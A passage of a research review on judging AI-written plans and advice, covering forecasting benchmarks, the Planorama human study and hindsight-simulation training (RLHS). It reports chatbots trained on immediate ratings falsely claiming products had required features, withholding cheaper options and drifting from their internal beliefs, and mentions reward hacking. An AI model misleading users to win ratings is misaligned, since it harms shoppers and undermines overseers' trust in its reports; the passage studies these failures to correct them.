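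Wang and colleagues put the cost of forecasting 16 candidates at about $6.30, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment. Because forecasts are cheaper, research agents such as ForeAgent first predict which of their programs will do best and then run those programs to check. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues raised one agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711 by adding forecasts, and to 0.729 by also letting the forecaster run small pilot experiments.

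Early results from an experiment can also help predict its outcome, though not always reliably. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a small model trained on past runs forecast the outcomes of unfinished training runs well in most cases, but for reinforcement learning it did worse than assuming the latest score would stay the same.

### Beating a simple guess

A forecaster can look accurate because scores don't change much from one experiment to the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, therefore includes two naive forecasts for comparison, one that repeats the previous experiment's score and one that repeats the best score so far. The test covered 1,173 experiments from four tasks. For each experiment, a model read descriptions of the task and the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the series and their scores,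 and forecast the new score.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the series. An error of 1 means the forecast missed by as much as the score usually moves. They capped errors at 2 so that a few wild forecasts wouldn't dominate the average. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this noise alone produces an error of at least 0.211.

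The best models have an error of about 0.41, which closes half the gap between the first naive forecast and the noise. They have closed about 43% of the gap between the second, more accurate naive forecast and the noise. Their error has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. On Jaffe and Sherburn's fitted curve, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but the curve assumes that progress will continue until the error reaches the noise.

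Even in these comparisons, a forecaster's accuracy may come more from information about the task than about the idea. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the output of machine-learning programs. It was more accurate than much larger models that had only been given instructions, but simple statistics about each task already predicted many of the scores. This kind of accuracy, like that of METR's programmers, doesn't help anyone choose between two plans for the same task.

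### From programs to people

Plans that people carry out are harder to forecast in several ways. In most of these experiments, a program carried out the plan, and programs don't skip steps or lose patience. Bansal and colleagues had both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 carry out the same 66 ideas. The two models' results were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other for 58 ideas, including 25 for which they were identical, so a forecaster could almost ignore which model would do the work. By contrast, the executor was at fault in most of the failed attempts that Balepur and colleagues examined.

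The exceptions among the 66 ideas are closer to everyday advice. Some left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. In other cases, one model set its own time limit and stopped before training finished. Plans for people nearly always leave choices open, and people often stop early. A critic of such plans would have to forecast how different people would make those choices, and would have no equivalent of the code change that helped the strongest models forecast results.

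The finding about records probably does apply to plans for people. If results from past experiments help more than a stronger model, a critic of these plans may need records of people following plans, and better language models won't fully replace those records. Balepur and colleagues' 4,388 attempts outnumber Wang and colleagues' 2,653 experiments, but each attempt is much less informative because an experiment gives a fairly repeatable score, while one person's attempt gives a success or a failure that depends partly on the person.

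This noise also makes a critic hard to test. Suppose that the true success rates of plans have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that seven people try each plan, which leaves a standard error of about 19 points in its measured success rate. A critic that knew every true rate exactly would then have an $R^2$ of only

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 19^2} \approx 0.38$$

with the measured rates, which is lower than the 0.49 that Opus 5.5 achieved on machine-learning experiments. With 50 people per plan, the same perfect critic would reach about 0.82.

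## Measuring success by having people carry out the plans

People often carry out good plans badly, so some researchers argue that the only way to find out whether a plan helps is to have people use it. The best evidence for this view comes from Balepur and colleagues, who asked people to forecast which of two plans would help them and then measured how well people did with each.

### Forecast first, then follow a random plan

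Balepur and colleagues built a website called Planorama that uses 300 questions with definite answers, half of them maths word problems and half trivia questions that take several lookups. The researchers started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, and corrected or rewrote the many faulty ones. For each question, one of four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B or Llama 3 405B) wrote two plans of about three steps each. The plans had to differ in strategy and detail, and they couldn't give away the answer.

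The 126 participants saw a question with its two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. The site then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice. They saw its steps one at a time and had three minutes, with a calculator for maths and a Wikipedia search for trivia. The site recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

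Participants were asked to predict which plan would work, not which they liked, so a wrong pick is a failed forecast. But their pick didn't affect which plan they received, so they had little reason to think hard about it. A third of the participants skipped the comparison and did about as well as the others, which suggests that comparing the plans didn't change how people carried them out.

### Separating the plan from the person

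With about seven people per plan, one plan can easily get the stronger group by luck. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how hard a question is when different students answer different questions. The method gives each person $j$ a skill $\theta_j$ and each combination of question and plan $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$. The chance that the person answers correctly is

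$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A person whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The number $\gamma_i$, called the discriminability, sets how sharply success depends on skill.

In an invented example, two plans for the same question both have a discriminability of 1, and everyone who tries a given plan has the same skill.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
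|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Skill of the people who tried it | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Success rate among those people | 73% | 50% |
| Success rate for people of skill 0 | 38% | 62% |

Plan A has the better record only because better problem-solvers tried it. The model can account for this because it estimates all the skills and difficulties together, and a person's results on other questions provide most of the information about their skill.

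The full model also uses the time people take to answer. For correct answers, the predicted time is shorter the further a person's skill exceeds the difficulty. A single difficulty value reflects both accuracy and speed, and the plan with the lower value counts as more helpful. This value includes the difficulty of the question itself, but that is the same for both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

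When plans are compared by a single number, "more helpful" means more helpful to a typical participant, not necessarily to everyone. If one plan has higher discriminability than another, skilled people may do better with it while everyone else does worse. Plans with high discriminability tended to be long in maths, and in trivia they contained unusual instructions, such as looking for a timeline.

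### How well each forecast did

Balepur and colleagues compared nine ways of picking the more helpful plan. As a judge, GPT-4o read both plans and predicted which would help people more. As an agent, it carried out every plan with the same kinds of tools as the participants, and its pick was the plan it did better with. The last six were reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test. A tie from a judge or in the participants' vote counted as half right.

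| Forecaster | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority pick | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| QRM | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Skywork | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Nemotron | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| InternLM2 | 57.3% | 52.7% |
| ArmoRM | 56.7% | 52.0% |

On 150 questions, random guessing would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time, and both of the participants' scores are in that range. Over all 300 questions, the range for guessing is 44% to 56%. The participants' score of 53.8% is within this range, as are the scores of all six reward models. GPT-4o scored slightly above this range, both as a judge (57.5%) and as an agent (60.0%). An appendix to the paper gives the agent's trivia score as 58.0% instead of 62.7%, which makes little difference.

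The reward models were better at predicting what people would pick. They matched the participants' majority choice on 57% to 67% of the 300 questions, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched it on 68%. The reward models' result is unsurprising, since most reward models are trained on preferences. A language model trained on their scores would learn to write plans that people expect to work.

Such a model might even write worse plans for AI agents. The reward models picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Plan length is a likely reason, at least in trivia, where the judges and reward models favoured plans with more steps but the agent did better with fewer.

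The participants were worse at predicting a plan's accuracy than its speed. In maths, the majority picked the faster plan 61.3% of the time but the more accurate one only 49.7% of the time. They apparently had some idea of how long a plan would take but none of whether it would lead them to the right answer. However, the two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a count of right and wrong answers is a cruder measurement than a time in seconds.

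### Whether people know what helps them

Each person might know which plan suits them even if the majority's pick is wrong. Somebody good at mental arithmetic, for example, might rightly pick a plan that most people would find confusing. If so, developers could fix the problem by learning each user's preferences separately.

Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so people received the plan they had picked about half the time and the one they had rejected otherwise. Their accuracy and speed were about the same either way, which suggests that they couldn't tell which plan would help them more.

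This is the most convincing test in the study, because it never has to decide which plan in a pair is better. It compares the average over many hundreds of attempts with another such average. Its weakness is that even a fairly good forecaster would gain only a little. If the success rates of the two plans differ by $d$ on average, and people pick the better one with probability $q$, then following their pick instead of the other plan raises their success rate by about

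$$(2q - 1)\,d.$$

If $d$ is 10 percentage points, people who picked the better plan 70% of the time would gain 4 points. By a rough calculation, that is about the smallest difference this study could reliably detect in either subject. The result therefore rules out people being excellent judges of what helps them, but they could still have modest skill.

### What made a plan attractive

Balepur and colleagues then looked for features that predict which plan people prefer. They measured the number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. The table gives the share of the variation between plans that these features explain (adjusted $R^2$, which can fall slightly below zero).

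| What the features predict | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's and the reward models' preferences | 37% | 58% |
| Participants' preferences | 12% | 14% |
| Helpfulness to participants | −2% | 5% |

Participants preferred shorter plans. In maths, each extra step reduced a plan's share of the picks, relative to its rival, by about 12 percentage points, although length had no detectable effect on how well people did. In trivia, participants also preferred shorter plans, and these did help them do better. Participants in trivia, and the models in both subjects, also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, but the repetition had no detectable effect on success.

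The rows differ partly because the participants made about 19 comparisons per question but only about seven attempts per plan. The measurements of helpfulness therefore contain more random error, which no feature can explain. Even so, the models' preferences are very easy to predict from features that require no understanding of the plan.

In 129 of the 300 questions, most participants preferred the less helpful plan. One question asks how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers in each game. The more popular plan uses season totals. It subtracts 60 and 150 from 345, which leaves 135 points from three-pointers that participants must still convert into shots per game. The other plan starts with 23 points per game, subtracts 4 and 10, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Only 30% of the people who followed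 the popular plan got the right answer on the first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people preferred the popular plan because it follows the familiar advice to add everything up before dividing. It also involves larger numbers, which make mistakes more likely.

Another question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Participants preferred the second, perhaps because it sounds more specific. Five people who followed it typed the phrase into the search box and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. The preferred plan had a success rate of 67%, compared with 100% for the other. As with the Auckland Aces question, the problem appeared only when people used the search engine.

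### Correct steps, badly carried out

Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts to carry out the least helpful plans. The most common cause of failure was that people executed correct steps badly. A plan can therefore be unhelpful without being wrong, so developers can't replace testing with people by rewarding correctness alone.

One plan told people to multiply the number of letters in the name "Jessica" by the cost per bracelet. A participant multiplied 6 by 2 instead of 7 by 2. Neither a program that checks plans against a formal model nor a careful human reader would find an error in the instruction.

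It is less clear how much the plan contributes to such mistakes. Anyone can miscount the letters in a name, and if people make such mistakes equally often with every plan, the mistakes don't help in choosing between plans. They count against a plan only if it leads to more of them than the alternative does, as the basketball plan with the large numbers may have done, and it takes many attempts to detect such a difference.

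### The same gap in other tasks

People's opinions of an AI can also differ from its results outside maths and trivia. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people played a decision-making game alongside various AI partners. A partner's performance had no significant influence on which one they preferred, but they liked partners that let them contribute. They formed these opinions after playing, just as METR's programmers still believed after using AI that it had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. Using something evidently doesn't guarantee a sound opinion of it, so people who argue for execution feedback want to measure results rather than ask users for their opinions.

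*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of an AI agent for spreadsheets, provides weaker evidence because it compares participants' opinions of both the process and the results. Participants preferred working in the agent's "Plan Mode" on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but they thought their finished spreadsheets were about as good without it.

Test scores for AI models can also be a poor guide to how much the models help people. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers worked with different language models. They were more productive with models that scored higher on coding benchmarks, but the gains in productivity weren't proportional to the gains in score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where novices with access to language models got further through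 the procedures but weren't more likely to complete them in the time available. The paper warns that benchmarks written by experts, for experts, may overstate how useful a model is to untrained people.

Researchers still train models that judge plans on human preferences, mainly because preferences are easy to collect. For example, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses only 1,130 human comparisons to train a reward model that scores plans for repairing harm an agent has caused on a computer.

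### Why a perfect forecaster would score below 100%

The noise that limits a perfect critic's $R^2$ also limits the scores in Planorama. Balepur and colleagues labelled one plan in each pair as more helpful based on about seven attempts with each. (The paper's summary gives averages of nine for maths and eight for trivia, which is more than its totals imply.) When the label is wrong, a forecaster who correctly picks the more helpful plan loses a point.

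Suppose one plan works for 80% of people and its rival for 70%, and seven people try each. The better plan gets more successes 55% of the time, the worse plan gets more 22% of the time, and the two tie 22% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the better plan comes out ahead in 66% of cases, so a forecaster who always picked the better plan would score about 66% on a large set of such pairs.

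| True success rates | Better plan looks better, 7 attempts each | Better plan looks better, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 59% | 80% |
| 80% and 70% | 66% | 95% |
| 90% and 60% | 91% | over 99% |

A simple formula shows what this does to the scores. Let $r$ be the share of pairs labelled correctly and $q$ the share in which the forecaster picks the truly better plan. The forecaster agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured score is

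$$m = qr + (1-q)(1-r), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{m - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2r - 1}.$$

If two thirds of the labels are right, the forecaster's true accuracy is three times as far from 50% as its measured accuracy. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to the published scores, under two guesses about the share of labels that are right.

| Forecaster | Measured | True accuracy if 67% of labels are right | True accuracy if 80% of labels are right |
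|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, maths | 52.0% | 56% | 53% |
| Participants, trivia | 55.7% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4o as judge, maths | 58.7% | 76% | 64% |
| GPT-4o as judge, trivia | 56.3% | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o agent, maths | 57.3% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4o agent, trivia | 62.7% | 88% | 71% |

These figures are not estimates of the forecasters' true accuracy. The correction also triples the sampling error, from about ±8 percentage points to about ±24. The formula assumes that the forecaster's mistakes are independent of the errors in the labels. In practice, both are probably most common when the two plans are nearly equal, and if so, the formula overstates the forecaster's accuracy. Still, we can't tell from a score of 62.7% alone whether a poor forecaster was tested against good labels or a good forecaster against poor ones.

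The paper's appendix contains two checks on the labels. In the first, five runs of the estimation procedure gave the same answer about which plan was more helpful in every pair. All five used the same attempts, so this shows that the calculation is stable but not whether another group of participants would produce the same labels. In the second, Balepur and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of each person's attempts and tested it on the rest. Its fit to people's accuracy was only about 5% worse on the new attempts, but its fit to their times was about 75% worse. This is closer to testing whether the labels would hold up on new data, but it tests predictions of single attempts, which a model can make well from people's skill and the questions' difficulty alone. The most useful check would be to split the participants at random into two halves, label every pair separately from each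 half's attempts, and count how often the labels agree.

The better plan in each pair had clearly higher accuracy than the worse one, but this doesn't by itself show that the plans differ, because Balepur and colleagues used the same results to decide which plan was better. Two equally good plans with a true success rate of 80% would show an average gap of 16 percentage points after seven attempts each. The agent's score of 60% is better evidence that the labels contain some truth, because an agent that never saw the participants' results would match random labels only about half the time.

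The labels are probably also better than the illustration implies. They take into account times and people's skills as well as counts of correct answers, and some pairs, like the basketball plans, differ enormously. Mistakes about nearly equal plans do little harm, since the slightly worse plan is almost as good for the user. The safest conclusion is that people's forecasts in Planorama were poor and that the true accuracy of the models' forecasts is unknown.

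Three other features of the study limit how far its findings apply to critics in general. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The tasks were short and had one right answer, unlike most problems people ask for advice about. Most importantly, none of the nine forecasters had learned from people's results, and Balepur and colleagues propose testing reward models trained on helpfulness.

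### What more attempts can buy

A much larger experiment shows that feedback from real outcomes works when there is enough of it. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied a free website where school students practise science questions. A student who answers wrongly gets help, such as a hint, a definition or a paragraph from the lesson, and then tries again. Experts had written several kinds of help for most questions, but they find it hard to predict which kind will work best.

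For several months the site chose the help at random. Schmucker and colleagues then calculated which option had the best results for each of the 10,210 questions whose options had all been used at least 100 times. In 166,000 live practice sessions, students who got these options did significantly better than students who got random ones. Another team had earlier run an experiment with an average of 6.5 uses per option. Its learned choices were only slightly better than random, which the team attributed to the small sample. Planorama had about as many attempts per plan as that experiment had uses per option.

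Even with this much data, the outcome that mattered most wasn't always the best signal for choosing help. The site's designers cared about a student's performance over the whole session, but this depends on many things besides one hint. Schmucker and colleagues found that, for the average question, choosing the help after which most students got the second attempt right improved performance over the whole session more than choosing by session results directly. The second attempt is a narrower measure, but it varies much less by chance. They therefore used session results only for questions where the evidence was strong enough. A critic could likewise be valuable if it replaced a noisy outcome with a steadier prediction.

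They also looked for students who needed different help from everybody else. Some hints affected students differently, but the differences were often too small for personalised choices to improve much on giving everyone the same hint. This fits Planorama's finding that people's own picks didn't help them individually.

A serious limitation for training a language model is that the method keeps a separate record for each hint and can't score a hint that nobody has tried. A language model writes a new plan for nearly every request, so developers need a critic that can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar plans.

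Researchers who build AI tutors have come closest to such a critic. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a model that reads a tutoring conversation and predicts whether the student will answer the next question correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect reply at random, the model assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, so the model can score well by recognising weak students and hard questions. The test conversations also used a language model as the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) likewise rewards a tutor for how much a simulated student learns, and acknowledges that such a student lacks the working memory and feelings of a real one.

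Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained their critic on records of real learners. For chess, they used 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess to train a small language model to predict the moves such players make, including bad ones, and to revise a bad move after reading a tutor's advice. They then used this simulated player to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a player's mistake, the simulated player chooses a new move, and the tutor earns a reward if a chess program rates the new move higher. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's comments free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and 75.7% for one with no such training.

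The improvement may not come from the simulated player. The reward also included a check that penalised comments that misdescribed the board, and the version with GPT-5.4 had no such check. The critic was also not trained on cases where a player had read the advice and moved again. The chess records contain moves that people really played, but a language model wrote the advice, and the "revised" move that the critic learned to give was the chess program's recommendation. Yang and colleagues judged the tutors by experts' ratings of their comments, and did not measure whether players who read the comments played better afterwards.

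## Giving evaluators simulated outcomes

Evaluators can be shown an outcome simulated by a language model before they rate anything. This is a compromise between asking people for forecasts and having them follow every plan. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It argues that simulating outcomes requires few resources and removes the trained model's incentive to mislead people, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

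### The incentive to raise expectations

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't used the product yet, so the rating depends on how good the shopper expects the product to be. Most of what the shopper knows about the product came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by helping the shopper choose well or by making a bad choice sound good. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including false claims. Balepur and colleagues' participants misjudged plans even though nobody had optimised the plans to impress them, and training on such forecasts would also push models to write plans that impress people.

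In one of Liang and colleagues' test conversations, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the product list.

| Television | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation told the shopper that B had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought B. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

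Liang and colleagues score each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. If B lacks 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 0.77 and buying B scores −1.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s, z)$ is the average utility of what a shopper in that state of mind would go on to do. The foresight value averages this over the shopper's own beliefs, $b$, and the hindsight value averages it over the beliefs of a world model, $P^W$:

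$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[EU(s,z)].$$

The state of mind $z$ matters to both values because the conversation affects what the shopper buys. But $z$ also determines $b$, so the chatbot's words can raise the foresight value without improving the purchase. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so its predictions about the televisions stay the same whatever the chatbot writes.

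In training, an evaluator compares conversations from two shops that stock the same televisions. Suppose one chatbot's false claim leaves the evaluator 95% sure that television B has 8K, while the world model's estimate is 20% (both probabilities are invented). If B does have 8K, buying it scores 1 and buying television C scores only 0.70, because C costs more than necessary.

| Conversation leads to | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
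|---|---|---|
| Buying B | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Buying C | 0.72 | 0.94 |

An evaluator who relies on foresight prefers the conversation with the false claim, and would at any confidence above 87%. Training therefore pushes the chatbot to sound convincing. If the evaluator has hindsight instead, nothing the chatbot writes about B changes the 20%, so the chatbot can score better only by leading the shopper to a better purchase.

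The example also shows why an inaccurate world model can help. If the world model gave B a 50% chance of having 8K, it would still value buying C at 0.85 and buying B at 0. But a world model that gave B a 90% chance would favour buying B every time. Liang and colleagues are right that nothing the chatbot says can cause such an error in the world model, but the chatbot could still learn which products the world model overrates and recommend those. The robot world models that showed successful grasps when the gripper had missed pose the same danger.

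### How much of the future an evaluator must see

Liang and colleagues prove a result about evaluators who see only the first $N$ steps of what follows a conversation. The proof assumes that the reward at each step lies between fixed limits, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor $\gamma$. It also assumes that the evaluator chooses between outcomes as in the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out everything after step $N$ then changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

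$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 18 if the evaluator sees no later steps, as in ordinary RLHF, and 0.09 if the evaluator sees 50 later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives later rewards more weight, the evaluator has to see more than 750 steps for the limit to fall to 0.09.

The theorem covers outcomes that are cut short but gives no bound on the harm from outcomes that are simulated inaccurately. The case for using an inaccurate world model rests on the argument about incentives and the experiments.

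### Training chatbots to give advice

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each task offered three options with eight features, each of which was present, absent or unspecified. The chatbots were two of Meta's small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It supplied 11,000 comparisons for each setting, so none of the training ratings came from people.

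In the main version, called partial hindsight, the evaluator learned whether the chosen item met the customer's requirement. Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots with PPO and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B.

| Training method | Evaluator sees | World model | Satisfaction, −1 to 1 | True utility |
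|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | conversation only | none | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | conversation and outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | conversation and outcome | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | conversation only | none | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | conversation and outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. No purchase scores below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. On average, the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing, yet most gave the chatbot five out of five. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course settings.

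Hindsight made the average utility positive, at 0.18, but a perfect adviser would average about 0.70. This estimate assumes that features are equally often present, absent and unspecified, and that an unspecified feature counts as missing, so at least one of three items is suitable in about 70% of tasks. Using the much smaller Llama-2-7B as the world model lowered the average only to 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough simulator can be good enough, at least for shopping.

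*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how ordinary training had affected the Llama-3-8B chatbot's claims. In equal numbers of test cases, the cheapest item had the requested feature, lacked it or had no entry for it.

| Cheapest item's feature | Chatbot says it is present, before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
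| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

From these figures, when the chatbot said the feature was present, the list confirmed it 73% of the time before training and only 39% afterwards. The probabilities it assigned internally lost less accuracy than its claims did, so training had mainly changed what it reported. True but misleading statements also became more harmful to shoppers, and after training they did more harm than unsupported claims. A fact-checker reading the conversation sentence by sentence would pass such statements, but a simulated purchase can expose the harm.

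### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, in a study with 200 people. Each person did one of ten shopping tasks with one of the chatbots, choosing from preset questions and reading answers generated in advance. After deciding what to buy, they rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and a return counted as regret.

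| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within the standard error of about 0.14. Developers who collected only these ratings would have concluded the two chatbots were equally good. The chatbot trained with hindsight did much better on all three other measures. A shopper's first impression is a better guide to a purchase when the chatbot describes products truthfully, so this chatbot's immediate ratings were also correlated with true utility, while the other's showed no detectable correlation.

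These differences are large, but there were only ten tasks. The significance tests treat participants as independent, even though those who did the same task with the same chatbot chose among the same prepared answers. The advantage was consistent across tasks, so it probably isn't due to one odd task. Still, all ten tasks involved shopping, and nobody spent their own money or had to use what they chose.

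### When the outcome is harder to simulate

Even in a simulated shop, the outcome shown to the evaluator can omit important information. One shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models on the list had them, one for $950 and one for $770, and a third model for $584 had no entry for its racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the shopper that only the $950 model was suitable, and the shopper bought it. An evaluator who learns only that the purchased dishwasher has adjustable racks will be satisfied, without knowing that the shopper could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may therefore encourage a chatbot to withhold information. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator the full outcome information, but outside a simulated shop nobody knows what every alternative would have led to.

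A shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because the product list determines whether a television is suitable. To simulate someone following the Auckland Aces plan, a world model would have to predict what the person types into the search box, which page comes up and whether the person notices that it is the wrong one. Such a simulator is itself predicting whether the plan will succeed, so evaluators who trust it will repeat its mistakes. The GPT-4o agent in Balepur and colleagues' study was close to such a simulator, and it picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often than the participants did. Showing evaluators its attempts might have improved their ratings somewhat, but many of the ratings would still have been wrong.

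Errors also accumulate over a long plan. In a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. If errors were independent, a simulator with that accuracy would get all the decisions in a thirty-decision plan right only 21% of the time. Some errors wouldn't affect the outcome, but others would make the rest of the simulation wrong too. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a language model may be inadequate for processes with many stages.

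### Later simulators

*CollabLLM* (2025) later used simulated consequences as rewards, scoring each response by how the rest of the conversation goes with a simulated user. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. However, the simulated user reacts to the model's wording throughout, so the outcome isn't separate from the model's words, unlike the product list in RLHS.

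*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on a world model's predictions of how users will respond to an item. The predictions changed sensibly when the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one-star ratings. The paper describes the world model as a useful stand-in for a reward, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". But users can engage with an item without benefiting from it. If a simulator predicts only whether the user will be pleased, training on its predictions can bring back the incentive that Liang and colleagues wanted to remove.

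The wrong training can also make a simulator worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested this on a simulated robot pushing an object, where the researchers could calculate the true probability of every outcome. The language model's estimates of the chance of a hazard were initially off by 2.4 percentage points. Training on pairwise preferences then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that could not occur. Training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. Developers who want to show evaluators realistic consequences should therefore train the simulator on records of what happened rather than on people's judgments of which simulated future looks more plausible.

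### Imagined and real hindsight

It takes less work to ask evaluators to imagine the consequences themselves. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 similarly when asked which advice was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o's when asked about long-term benefit. The wording of the question can change which model people prefer, but a judgement about long-term benefit is still a forecast and doesn't show which answer is right. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) also asks raters about longer-term help and calls their answers predictions.

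In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected hindsight from real life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots. It asked again when an email suggested that they had acted on the advice, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

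The direction fits Liang and colleagues' finding that immediate ratings are too generous. The evidence is weak, though, because only trust changed significantly among the five measures ($p = 0.045$), and more than two thirds of the conversations were about homework. An email also doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. But the method could give RLHS the real cases it lacks for checking simulated outcomes.

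A simulation covering even two days is too short for judging personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people for the UK's AI Security Institute. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being. A world model that predicted greater happiness from sensible advice would have shown evaluators an improvement that, on average, didn't last.

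## Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

Some safety researchers would reward an AI agent for what an overseer expects a step to achieve, even when they could wait to see the actual result. They worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Training on outcomes reinforces any means of reaching them, including means that no overseer would have allowed, even though a model can't improve a real outcome by describing it favorably. Other researchers reward forecasts because nobody can carry out enough of the plans to train on the results.

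### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

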